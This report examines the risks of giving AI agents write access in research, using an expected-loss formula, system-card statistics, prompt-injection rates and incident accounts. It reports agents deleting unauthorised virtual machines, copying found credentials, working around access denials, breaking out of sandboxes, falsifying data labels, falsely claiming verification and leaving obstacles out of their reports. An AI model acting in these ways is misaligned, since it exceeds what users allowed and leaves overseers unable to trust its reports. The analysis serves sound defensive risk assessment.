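# Risks of giving AI agents write access to files, shells and APIs in research

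## What write access is and how to measure the risk it adds

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task a person has given it, choosing the series of actions itself. Researchers use agents to clean data, run analyses, submit computing jobs and maintain code. Write access is any permission that lets an agent change the state of something, for example by overwriting a file, running a program, submitting a job or reconfiguring a service. An agent without write access can only read and make proposals, and a person decides what to do with them. Write access saves that person time but also lets the agent do damage, and the amount of damage to expect depends heavily on what the agent can write to.

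Researchers have taken up agents of this kind quickly. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code, according to Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). (Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells one such agent, Claude Code.) Adoption was higher among economists, at 39% in a survey from the same months cited in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026).

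### From a request to a changed file

Gunsilius and colleagues describe a typical case. A researcher who wants to know how the minimum wage affects employment puts the datasets in a folder, starts an agent there, and gives it the question and the study design. The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and reports an estimate.

The model on its own produces only text. A program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into action and enforces the permissions the user has set. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and return the output". The harness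 carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

In the minimum-wage study, the agent might read the first rows of the employment file, write a script that removes duplicates and recodes missing values, run it, save a cleaned file, fit a regression, and save a table of results. Reading the rows changes nothing. The agent performs a write each time it saves the script, the cleaned file or the table. Running the script also counts as a write, because one command can change any number of files. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may access, similarly puts tools that change data in the same "write/execute" class as tools that set off dealings with outside parties.

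A harmful write is a change that the user did not want and that takes effort to fix. The cause can be an error, as when the agent saves the cleaned data under the raw file's name and destroys the original. It can also be overreach, as when the agent deletes old output folders to make room without being asked. A third cause is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a downloaded codebook, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Some harmful writes produce no error message. A Harvard Physics collection of examples for scientists includes a warning from Thomas Manandhar-Richardson, who has used agents for all research work since October 2025, that agents sometimes drop rows with missing values, or replace the missing values with zeros, without mentioning it.

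### What a shell and an API add

The narrowest useful form of write access is a file editor, a tool that changes the contents of files the agent names. The harness can make these edits fairly safe. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program copies each file before the agent edits it, so the user can restore the earlier version.

A shell is a text interface for starting programs. An agent with a shell can run any program the user can run, with the user's permissions, unless something restricts it. That includes package managers, version-control tools, database clients and the commands that submit jobs to a cluster. The usual restriction is a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a program can read, write or contact.

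An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, often over a network. An agent can use APIs to change a laboratory database, a cloud storage bucket or a code repository on other machines. To do so it needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token, whose scope determines which actions the agent can take and which resources it can reach. Protections on the user's own computer don't cover these changes. Anthropic warns that Claude Code cannot take a restorable copy before an action on a remote database or deployment. OpenAI treats approval for calls to connected apps separately because these calls can have side effects without any shell command or file change. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

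In practice, shell access often includes API access. Many researchers keep credentials in files in their home directory, and an agent with a shell and a network connection can often use them to call APIs, whether or not anyone meant to allow it.

Each of these additions enlarges the blast radius, which is everything that one mistake or compromise can damage without anyone granting a new permission. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineers split an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. They report that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while every extension of access has increased the possible damage. They also think an organisation can deploy an agent far more broadly if it has read-only access to a database than if it writes to the live system.

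Read access also carries risk, because an agent that can read a secret and reach the internet can send the secret out. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that asked it to copy out cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

### The baseline: the agent reads, a person writes

Marginal risk here means the expected loss with write access minus the expected loss when the agent can only read and a person makes the changes. Claude Code offers a read-only arrangement in its Plan mode, where the agent explores and proposes changes without editing the user's source files. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a read-only setting in which Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Ordinary chatbots work this way by default, since the user has to copy their suggestions across by hand.

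The person in this baseline makes mistakes too. A researcher who runs the agent's cleaning script will catch some of its errors, miss others, and add a few of their own, such as running it in the wrong folder or on last month's data. Anthropic makes a similar point about the prompt that leaked the credentials, remarking that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. So write access is not to blame for every loss that follows an agent's write. The person is also slower, which takes more working time but limits how many mistakes they can make in a month.

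Marginal risk can mean quite different things depending on the baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that AI developers who report it compare their models variously with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They worry that when the baseline keeps moving, each step looks small while the total risk climbs. A research group can make the same mistake if it judges each new permission against the permissions its agents already have. That comparison is still useful for some decisions, and Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, use it to judge a proposed change to an agent that is already running. But measuring the total risk that write access has added requires a baseline that stays at read-only.

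### A formula for expected loss

Risk analysts commonly define risk as expected harm, the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity. *CENTRY* (2026), which applies this definition to AI, draws the consequence that risk does not belong to a model alone: the same model can carry more or less of it depending on how people deploy it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn the idea into a product for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. They multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI help. Writes to research data need one more factor, because people can often undo them:

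expected loss = N × p × L × (1 − r)

- N is the number of writes in a given period, here a month.
- p is the chance that a write is harmful and that nothing stops it.
- L is the loss if nobody recovers anything, here in hours of work.
- r is the share of that loss that people recover, for instance from backups.

The marginal risk is this product for the agent minus the same product for the person. When both write to the same place, L and r are roughly the same, so the difference simplifies to L × (1 − r) × (N × p for the agent − N × p for the person). L and r depend on the target, while N and p depend on who is writing.

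Agents differ from people most obviously in N. Du and colleagues observe that designers of access controls assumed people would take actions, right or wrong, at a limited rate, but agents act at machine speed. Harvard Physics lists the example of Chris Blattman of the University of Chicago, who used Claude Code to catalogue 630,000 Dropbox files and free 480 GB of disk space in a session of four to six hours. Better models and safeguards lower p but don't bring it to zero. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee, which holds with some probability and depends on the input.

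This example uses invented numbers. An agent makes 2,000 writes a month, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful and is not stopped. A person working from a read-only agent's proposals makes 100 writes a month, of which 1 in 50,000 is harmful and is not stopped. They work either in a local folder with snapshots (regular copies from which the user can restore files) or in a shared store without versioning, where an overwrite or deletion leaves no earlier copy.

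| Target (invented numbers) | L | r | Agent's expected loss | Person's expected loss | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local folder with snapshots | 40 hours | 0.95 | 0.04 hours a month | 0.004 hours a month | 0.036 hours a month |
| Unversioned shared store | 4,000 hours | 0 | 80 hours a month | 8 hours a month | 72 hours a month |

Write access adds about two minutes of expected loss a month in the local folder and 72 hours in the shared store. The agent's expected loss is ten times the person's in both cases, so the ratio alone would make the two decisions look alike. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why marginal risk should be stated in absolute terms: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

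The agent in this example has half the person's error rate per write, and its expected loss is higher only because it makes more writes. If the person made all 2,000 writes, the expected loss for the shared store would be 160 hours a month, twice the agent's figure. The formula counts only losses and leaves out the extra work the agent gets done, so a group should weigh the 72 hours against the time the agent saves. The group still bears that loss every month, even though the agent's error rate per write is lower.

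p differs by a factor of 2 between the two writers. Between the two targets, L differs by a factor of 100 and the unrecovered share, 1 − r, by a factor of 20, for a combined factor of 2,000. Better behaviour alone would reduce the agent's expected loss in the shared store to the person's 8 hours only if p fell tenfold, to one in a million. Keeping old versions would raise r from 0 to 0.95 and reduce the same agent's expected loss to 4 hours.

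There are reasons to expect real numbers to follow this pattern, although invented ones cannot prove it. A single setting often controls whether a store keeps old versions, and it can change r from nearly 1 to 0. L can range from an afternoon's output to a group's data from several years. Real values of p must come from measuring how often agents make harmful changes, and the invented value could easily be too low. If the agent's p were a hundred times higher, the expected loss would be 4 hours a month for the local folder, which many groups would accept, and 8,000 hours a month for the shared store.

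### Where the formula fails

With these numbers, an expected loss of 80 hours a month means one loss of 4,000 hours, about two years of one person's work, every 50 months or so. The chance that a given year passes without any harmful write is about 79%, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the arrangement is safe. A large institution might average such losses over many groups, but a doctoral student with one dataset can't. Zhao and colleagues therefore allow for summaries other than the mean, such as conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over some worst fraction of cases. Over the worst 1% of months, the average loss is about 4,000 hours for the agent in the shared store, about 800 for the person, and about 2 for the agent in the local folder.

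The formula also treats L and r as fixed, but some accidents change both together. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, discusses a database incident in which the agent could reach both the primary data and the recovery data. If the snapshots of the local folder sit on the same disk and a stray command deletes them along with the files, r drops from 0.95 to 0 and the loss from that accident is twenty times what the group had planned for. An average value of r can hide such cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 2,000 calls a month would take 16 irreversible actions, and those may well be the ones with the largest L.

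Several agents can fail together, because agents that run the same model on the same instructions tend to make the same mistake, and one poisoned file can mislead every agent that reads it. Zhao and colleagues add that agents can affect one another through shared memory, budgets or tools. These links don't change the average number of harmful writes as long as p already includes them, but they concentrate those writes in the same few days, when the people who would restore the data have too much to restore at once. Even a single agent can do harm through repetition. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service, which it has permission to do, because of a planted log entry. Each restart is minor, but together they keep the service down, and a value of L per write leaves out this combined harm.

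Finally, the loss L may have no known upper limit. If a credential can delete a dataset, its backups and other groups' data, L includes the value of all of them, and often nobody has listed everything the credential can reach. Multiplying an unknown L by a small p doesn't give a usable number, so the group has to narrow the credential's access before it can estimate the risk.

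## How often AI agents make harmful changes, and why

Most published measurements relevant to p, the chance that a write is harmful and that nothing stops it, come from system cards, the safety documents that AI companies publish with their new models. The failure rates range from about 1 in 1,600 in simulated everyday work to more than 1 in 4 in a test designed to provoke mistakes. Each test counts different things under different conditions, so none of these rates equals p, but they do show which kinds of harmful change are becoming rarer and which are not.

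### Error, overreach and injection

In a plain error, the agent is wrong about the facts. For example, it has the wrong path or assumes that a folder contains only temporary files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives "clean the folder" as an example of a simple instruction that can hide a dangerous operation. An agent might carry it out with a command in Git, the most common version-control program, that deletes files Git is not tracking. With one extra option, the command also deletes files Git has been told to ignore, and many researchers have Git ignore their datasets because the files are too large.

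In overreach, the agent does more than the user asked, usually to finish the task. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an unreleased OpenAI agent that had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page for its answer. The agent found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that.

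Outsiders can cause harmful changes through prompt injection, for example by hiding instructions in emails, websites or files that an agent reads. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models this way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

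These causes respond to different remedies. Double-checking paths reduces an agent's errors but won't stop it from overreaching if it believes the user would approve. Clear limits on the task reduce overreach but do little against an attacker who tells the agent to ignore them.

### Overwriting the user's work

OpenAI's longest-running measurement mostly covers mistakes. The company noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. Suppose a researcher changes a cut-off value in a script that an agent is revising. The agent sees a change it did not make, mistakes it for an error and overwrites the researcher's edit with the old version.

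To train against this, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the agent's practice tasks, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. It also built a test in which the agent must complete a coding task without overwriting changes and data that testers planted in its workspace. For a later model, OpenAI kept the training and added instructions to the harness telling the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

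| Model | Avoidance score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 at launch, 0.88 when retested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest of three) | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0.73 |

The first three scores come from the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card. The next three, up to the launch figure for GPT-5.5, come from a summary by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026), and the rest from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The AI commentator thezvi noted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that after the jump to 0.88, the agent still did not avoid the destructive action in 12% of cases.

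Part of the fall with GPT-5.6 may come from removing instructions to be careful. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with these extra instructions, but it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. Sol also matched GPT-5.5 on a stricter measure, finishing the task correctly without overwriting anything, though both did so only 44% of the time. A group that uses the cheaper Luna model should pay more attention to its score of 0.73.

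These scores are weak evidence of how often agents destroy data in ordinary use, because the testers plant a conflict on purpose and most sessions don't contain one. They are more useful for comparing models and for showing that agents still have trouble telling their own work from someone else's. Bayesiansapien's summary also reports how often an agent asked to undo its work reverses its own changes exactly and nothing else. GPT-5.5 did this 52% of the time. Asking an agent to "undo what you just did" is therefore risky in a folder where a person has also been working.

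### Doing more than the user asked

Overreach is harder to test with planted edits because it depends on what the user meant. OpenAI measures it by replaying its employees' past coding sessions. It removes the last turn of each conversation and has the new model produce a replacement. Another model simulates the responses of the files and services involved, so nothing real changes. A monitor then reads the new model's reasoning and actions and grades any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

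OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took grade-3 actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. The company attributes the increase partly to the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and says that instructions to keep going can make the behaviour worse. In general, it attributes such behaviour to the model being eager to finish and reading instructions loosely, so that it treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

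In one case OpenAI described, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed their working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. Sol was first mistaken about where the machines were, then overstepped its permission by choosing replacements. It could do this because its access wasn't limited to the machines the user had authorised it to delete.

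Two more cases from the same card closely resemble everyday research. A remote object-tracking job could not read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied the credentials to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it only to keep the pipeline running. In another session, Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. Restoring the draft from a backup would undo that edit, but only after someone noticed it.

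OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the best available numbers. Over 54,218 replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). If ten researchers each gave an agent 30 requests a day, 20 days a month, and their work resembled OpenAI's, Astra's rate would mean about four such flags a month and Sol's about eight.

These figures could overstate or understate the rate of harmful writes. Some flags concern data leaks or deception rather than writes, and a real harness would stop some of the actions. But the monitor looks for misbehaviour, so it would miss most honest mistakes, such as an error in a data-cleaning script. The simulation is also imperfect. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real session from each pair, it chose the simulated one about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them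 apart. If each replayed turn contained 20 writes, Astra's rate would be about 1 flag per 32,000 writes, roughly three times the invented value of p in the earlier example (1 in 100,000).

OpenAI also tested Sol and Astra in simulated workplaces. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but could always be completed safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in 0.0%. Unintended outcomes of any kind, including unauthorised purchases and leaks, occurred in 18.8% of tests with Sol and 3.4% with Astra. When OpenAI gave the agents a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol's rate of destructive actions also fell to 0.0%, with no change to the model.

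The newest OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out in November 2026. According to OpenAI's summary of their system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents' work. They were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This makes recovery harder, since a user who isn't told about a problem won't look for the damage.

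Anthropic tests whether its models stay within boundaries by placing them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting the scenarios in which they use files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did this in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The weakened sandbox made this access possible, and many research computers have no sandbox at all.

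### Prompt injection and the Rule of Two

Prompt injection succeeds more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a single attempt succeeded about 0.1% of the time, while repeated attempts succeeded in 5 to 6% of cases. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks, which place instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%. The security company Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. According to OpenAI, it estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

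If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At Astra's success rate of 0.21%, an attacker who planted a hundred poisoned documents would have a 19% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others and an attacker can learn from failures. Attackers are also getting better. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

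TechRepublic notes that such percentages are not the probability of a real breach. To estimate that probability, a group would need to know how many poisoned files, pages and messages its agents read. An agent that works only on the group's own measurements may never encounter one. An agent that reads strangers' code repositories and installs their packages is much more exposed, and the attacker decides how often to try.

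A successful injection does little damage if the agent can't do anything with it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule from the company behind Facebook, builds on this. The rule names three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change state or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have at most two of the three within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

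An agent might download a public codebook, open a restricted patient dataset and write to the laboratory database. The codebook could contain a hidden instruction to overwrite patient records. The research group can remove the untrustworthy input by having a person check the codebook first, or remove the sensitive access by having the agent work out the coding scheme on synthetic data. It can also remove the agent's ability to change state, so that the agent only proposes database changes and sends nothing outside. Without write access, the agent could still follow the hidden instruction and propose harmful changes, but a person would have a chance to see them before they reach any records.

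The rule is a good guide to when write access makes injection especially harmful, but meeting it does not make an agent safe. An agent that reads untrusted files and can write only to an ordinary project folder has two of the properties, so it meets the rule, but an attacker can still use it to wreck the folder. The rule also doesn't cover harmful changes that happen without an attack, as when an agent deleted the wrong virtual machines. An agent that reads only trusted material and has write access to a sensitive database meets the Rule of Two but can still delete the database by mistake.

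### Whether better models solve the problem

There is a serious case that harmful changes will become much rarer as models improve. Scores for avoiding overwriting rose from 0.66 to 0.88 in the few months between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Flags for severe misbehaviour halved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection became about 18 times less successful, and Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials at less than a tenth of Mythos 5's rate. If this continued for a few more generations, agents would be far less likely than people to make a harmful change, and giving them write access would reduce the total risk for many tasks.

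A "better" model can be more capable or better trained to stay within limits, and these don't always go together. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra are models of the same generation, and Sol is the more capable. Sol did slightly better at not overwriting the user's work, but in the simulated workplaces it had more unintended outcomes than Terra (18.8% against 13.5%), and indirect injections succeeded against it more often (3.77% against 3.32%). Capability seems to help with plain error but much less with the other causes. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes across its training, from the starting data to the grading of the model's work.

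More capable agents also find routes to a goal that a weaker one would miss. A weaker agent may stop at an "access denied" message because it has no other ideas. When OpenAI tested how models react to such barriers, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In one replayed session, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. Astra was denied access by the normal route, so it submitted a request to write the memberships directly into the underlying database through an administrative connection. A permission system that relied on the agent not knowing about that connection would have worked well with an older model, but not with Astra. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although it had fewer flags in total.

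Progress from one version to the next is also uneven. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model sometimes acted without permission, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The article describes a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to attack the software supply chain in simulated cybersecurity exercises, although it had looked safer in OpenAI's own tests. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for outside projects. A group's tests of one version may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

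Total harm can rise even as agents make fewer harmful changes per action, because it also depends on how much work they do and how much they can access. Astra's rate of severe flags is a little under half of Sol's, so a group that gives Astra more than about 2.1 times as much work as it gave Sol can expect more severe flags in total. Groups tend to give a better agent more work, since that is why they use it, and to trust it with more access. In the earlier example, moving an agent from the local folder to the unversioned shared store multiplied the expected loss per write by 2,000, a far larger factor than any improvement reported in the system cards.

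A better model is therefore worth having, but it is a poor reason to widen access. Fewer errors per action lower the expected loss if the agent's work and permissions stay the same, but the loss can easily rise if a group responds to each improvement by granting more autonomy and broader credentials. The group's instructions also matter, sometimes as much as a new model. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly.

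### What a clean record proves

Many groups will judge an agent by their own experience, most of which will be good. If each write is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harmful write in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. After n writes with no harm, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

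So after 3,000 clean writes, a group can exclude rates of harmful writes above about 1 in 1,000, but not lower rates. The agent in the earlier example would make that many writes in six weeks. As that example showed, many groups could accept the loss from a rate of 1 in 1,000 in the local folder with snapshots, but not in the unversioned shared store. Six clean weeks are therefore decent evidence for letting the agent keep writing to the folder, but almost no evidence about the store. To exclude rates above 1 in 100,000, the group would need 300,000 clean writes, which would take this agent twelve and a half years.

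Small tests can miss rare harmful behavior. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would find no falsification 84% of the time, and a test of 1,000 runs would find none 18% of the time. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The upper bound on the falsification rate is then 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700, which is strong evidence that falsification is rare for that task with that prompt.

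Astra's 0.0% for destructive actions also does not show that the true rate is zero. Astra scored 0.0% for disrupting services in the same workplace tests, but 0.3% when OpenAI repeated them with the confirmation policy, which should have made the agent more careful. The policy probably did not cause the increase, and the true rate was probably above zero all along. OpenAI warns that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

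The 3/n bound also assumes that every write is a separate trial under the same conditions. Writes within one session share instructions, files and often a misunderstanding. If 3,000 writes came from 60 sessions, and a session tends to go wrong as a whole or not at all, it is safer to use n = 60, which excludes only failure rates above about 5% of sessions. A new model version, a new dataset or a wider credential means restarting the count, at least in part. Developers' tests can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so awareness expressed in the models' reasoning does not explain the improvement.

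A group that never checks for silent failures, such as dropped rows or false claims of verification, will count the affected writes as successes. If a group's checks catch half of all harmful changes, 3,000 writes without a detected problem give an upper bound of about 1 in 500 on the rate of harmful changes. If the checks catch only a tenth, the upper bound is about 1 in 100.

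## Local files and the shell

Files on a researcher's own computer seem the safest for an agent to write to, because only one person uses them, a mistake affects only one machine, and a spare copy on another disk costs very little. In the invented example earlier, write access to the local folder with snapshots added only about two minutes of expected loss a month.

That figure assumed that the agent writes only inside the folder. An agent with an unrestricted shell may change files elsewhere, because it has all the user's permissions and can delete other projects, family photographs or the user's settings. A path that starts inside the folder can also lead out of it, since operating systems allow a folder entry to point somewhere else on the disk. Some writes do their damage later, when a program runs a file that the agent saved days before.

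### What 290 public reports contain

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on these losses. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) The researchers collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files across 13 harnesses. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue pages, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

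The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrate an attack method, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. To label impacts and causes, they first analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. The results therefore depend partly on an AI agent's labels, though people checked them.

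The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports where the relevant fact was unknown. Overwriting and similar writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. Some agents replaced real content with generated data, which is especially bad in research because the file still opens and looks plausible. In 42% of cases the harm reached outside the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Agents often have ordinary reasons to work outside it, since package managers write to shared folders and many programs read their settings from the user's home directory.

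In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but people who never notice harm don't report it, so the true share is probably lower.

Users could not fully recover from 40% of the losses (23% were total and 17% partial). They could reverse 31% easily and 29% with substantial effort. The 95% recovery rate for the local folder in the earlier example would be far too optimistic for many of these users. Some had no backup at all, and a backup does not help with a leaked password.

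The cause counts cover all 290 reports. They overlap, because one report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** | |
| Wrong action | 130 | Wrong goal 76, wrong scope 50, misused tool 27 |
| Instructions not followed | 56 | Ignored 38, lost from a long conversation 28 |
| Prompt injection | 21 | |
| **Harness** | **218** | |
| Failed guardrails | 147 | Shell bypassed the rules on other tools 77, filter missed the effect 52, sandbox too tight or too loose 41 |
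| Rigid policy | 130 | |
| **User** | **105** | |
| Approved everything automatically | 80 | |
| Approval prompt did not show the effect | 31 | |

In 28 reports, the harness dropped the user's instruction when it shortened the conversation to save space. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model would not have helped, because a model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. The harness appears as a cause more often than the model, but I would not read much into that ranking, because the 83 weaknesses include guardrail flaws that someone found before any agent did harm.

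These numbers don't give a rate per use, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, which may only reflect how many people use each and how readily they complain. Dramatic losses also attract more attention than small ones. A post about one of the deletions described below had 4.5 million views, according to an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database. The study is therefore much better evidence of how far the damage can spread and how often people fail to undo it than of p, the chance of a harmful write, which it can't help estimate.

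### Deleting live data through links

In September 2026 a developer had Claude Code repair a collection of programs for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, which relies on a since-deleted Reddit post, the developer told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working files alone. Ten of the agent's eleven jobs went smoothly. The exception was the last, which was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

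The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live working files rather than copies. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* explains that the existing build script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script. The script's safeguard against deleting linked folders protected only the junctions themselves, not the folders below them.

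A check for links can easily miss a folder inside a junction, because that folder is not itself a junction. Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction to `live\prices`. The check will catch `mirror\prices`, but `mirror\prices\2019` is an ordinary folder, so the check will miss it, and deleting its contents deletes the live prices for 2019.

The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 belonged to the old mirror and the other 48,218 were live. It deleted more than 500 files a second, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to save much.

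The script also destroyed most of the project's Git data. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of filenames, but the stored contents and history were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Unlike most agents in the 290 reports, this one reported the damage immediately and plainly, but Git could no longer restore the files. The instruction to leave the originals alone had not protected them because the agent's script treated them as part of the mirror.

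### Deleting the home directory

In July 2026 several people reported that Codex, running GPT-5.6, had deleted files it should not have touched. One of them, Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, lost nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task, according to Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a post on a blog about Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, investigated "a handful of reports" and published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

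According to Sottiaux, the model tried to point the environment variable HOME at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. An environment variable is a named value that the shell passes to the programs it starts. HOME normally holds the path of the user's home directory, and many programs look for their settings in whichever directory it names. A user can therefore run a program without disturbing the real settings by pointing HOME at an empty temporary folder, then delete that folder afterwards.

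An agent can easily delete the wrong files if it relies on a shell variable keeping its value between commands. A variable's new value lasts only as long as the shell that set it. An agent might set HOME to a temporary folder in one command, then clean up in another with `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. If the harness starts a fresh shell for each command, HOME has its old value again by the time the cleanup runs, and the same command deletes the user's files instead of the temporary ones.

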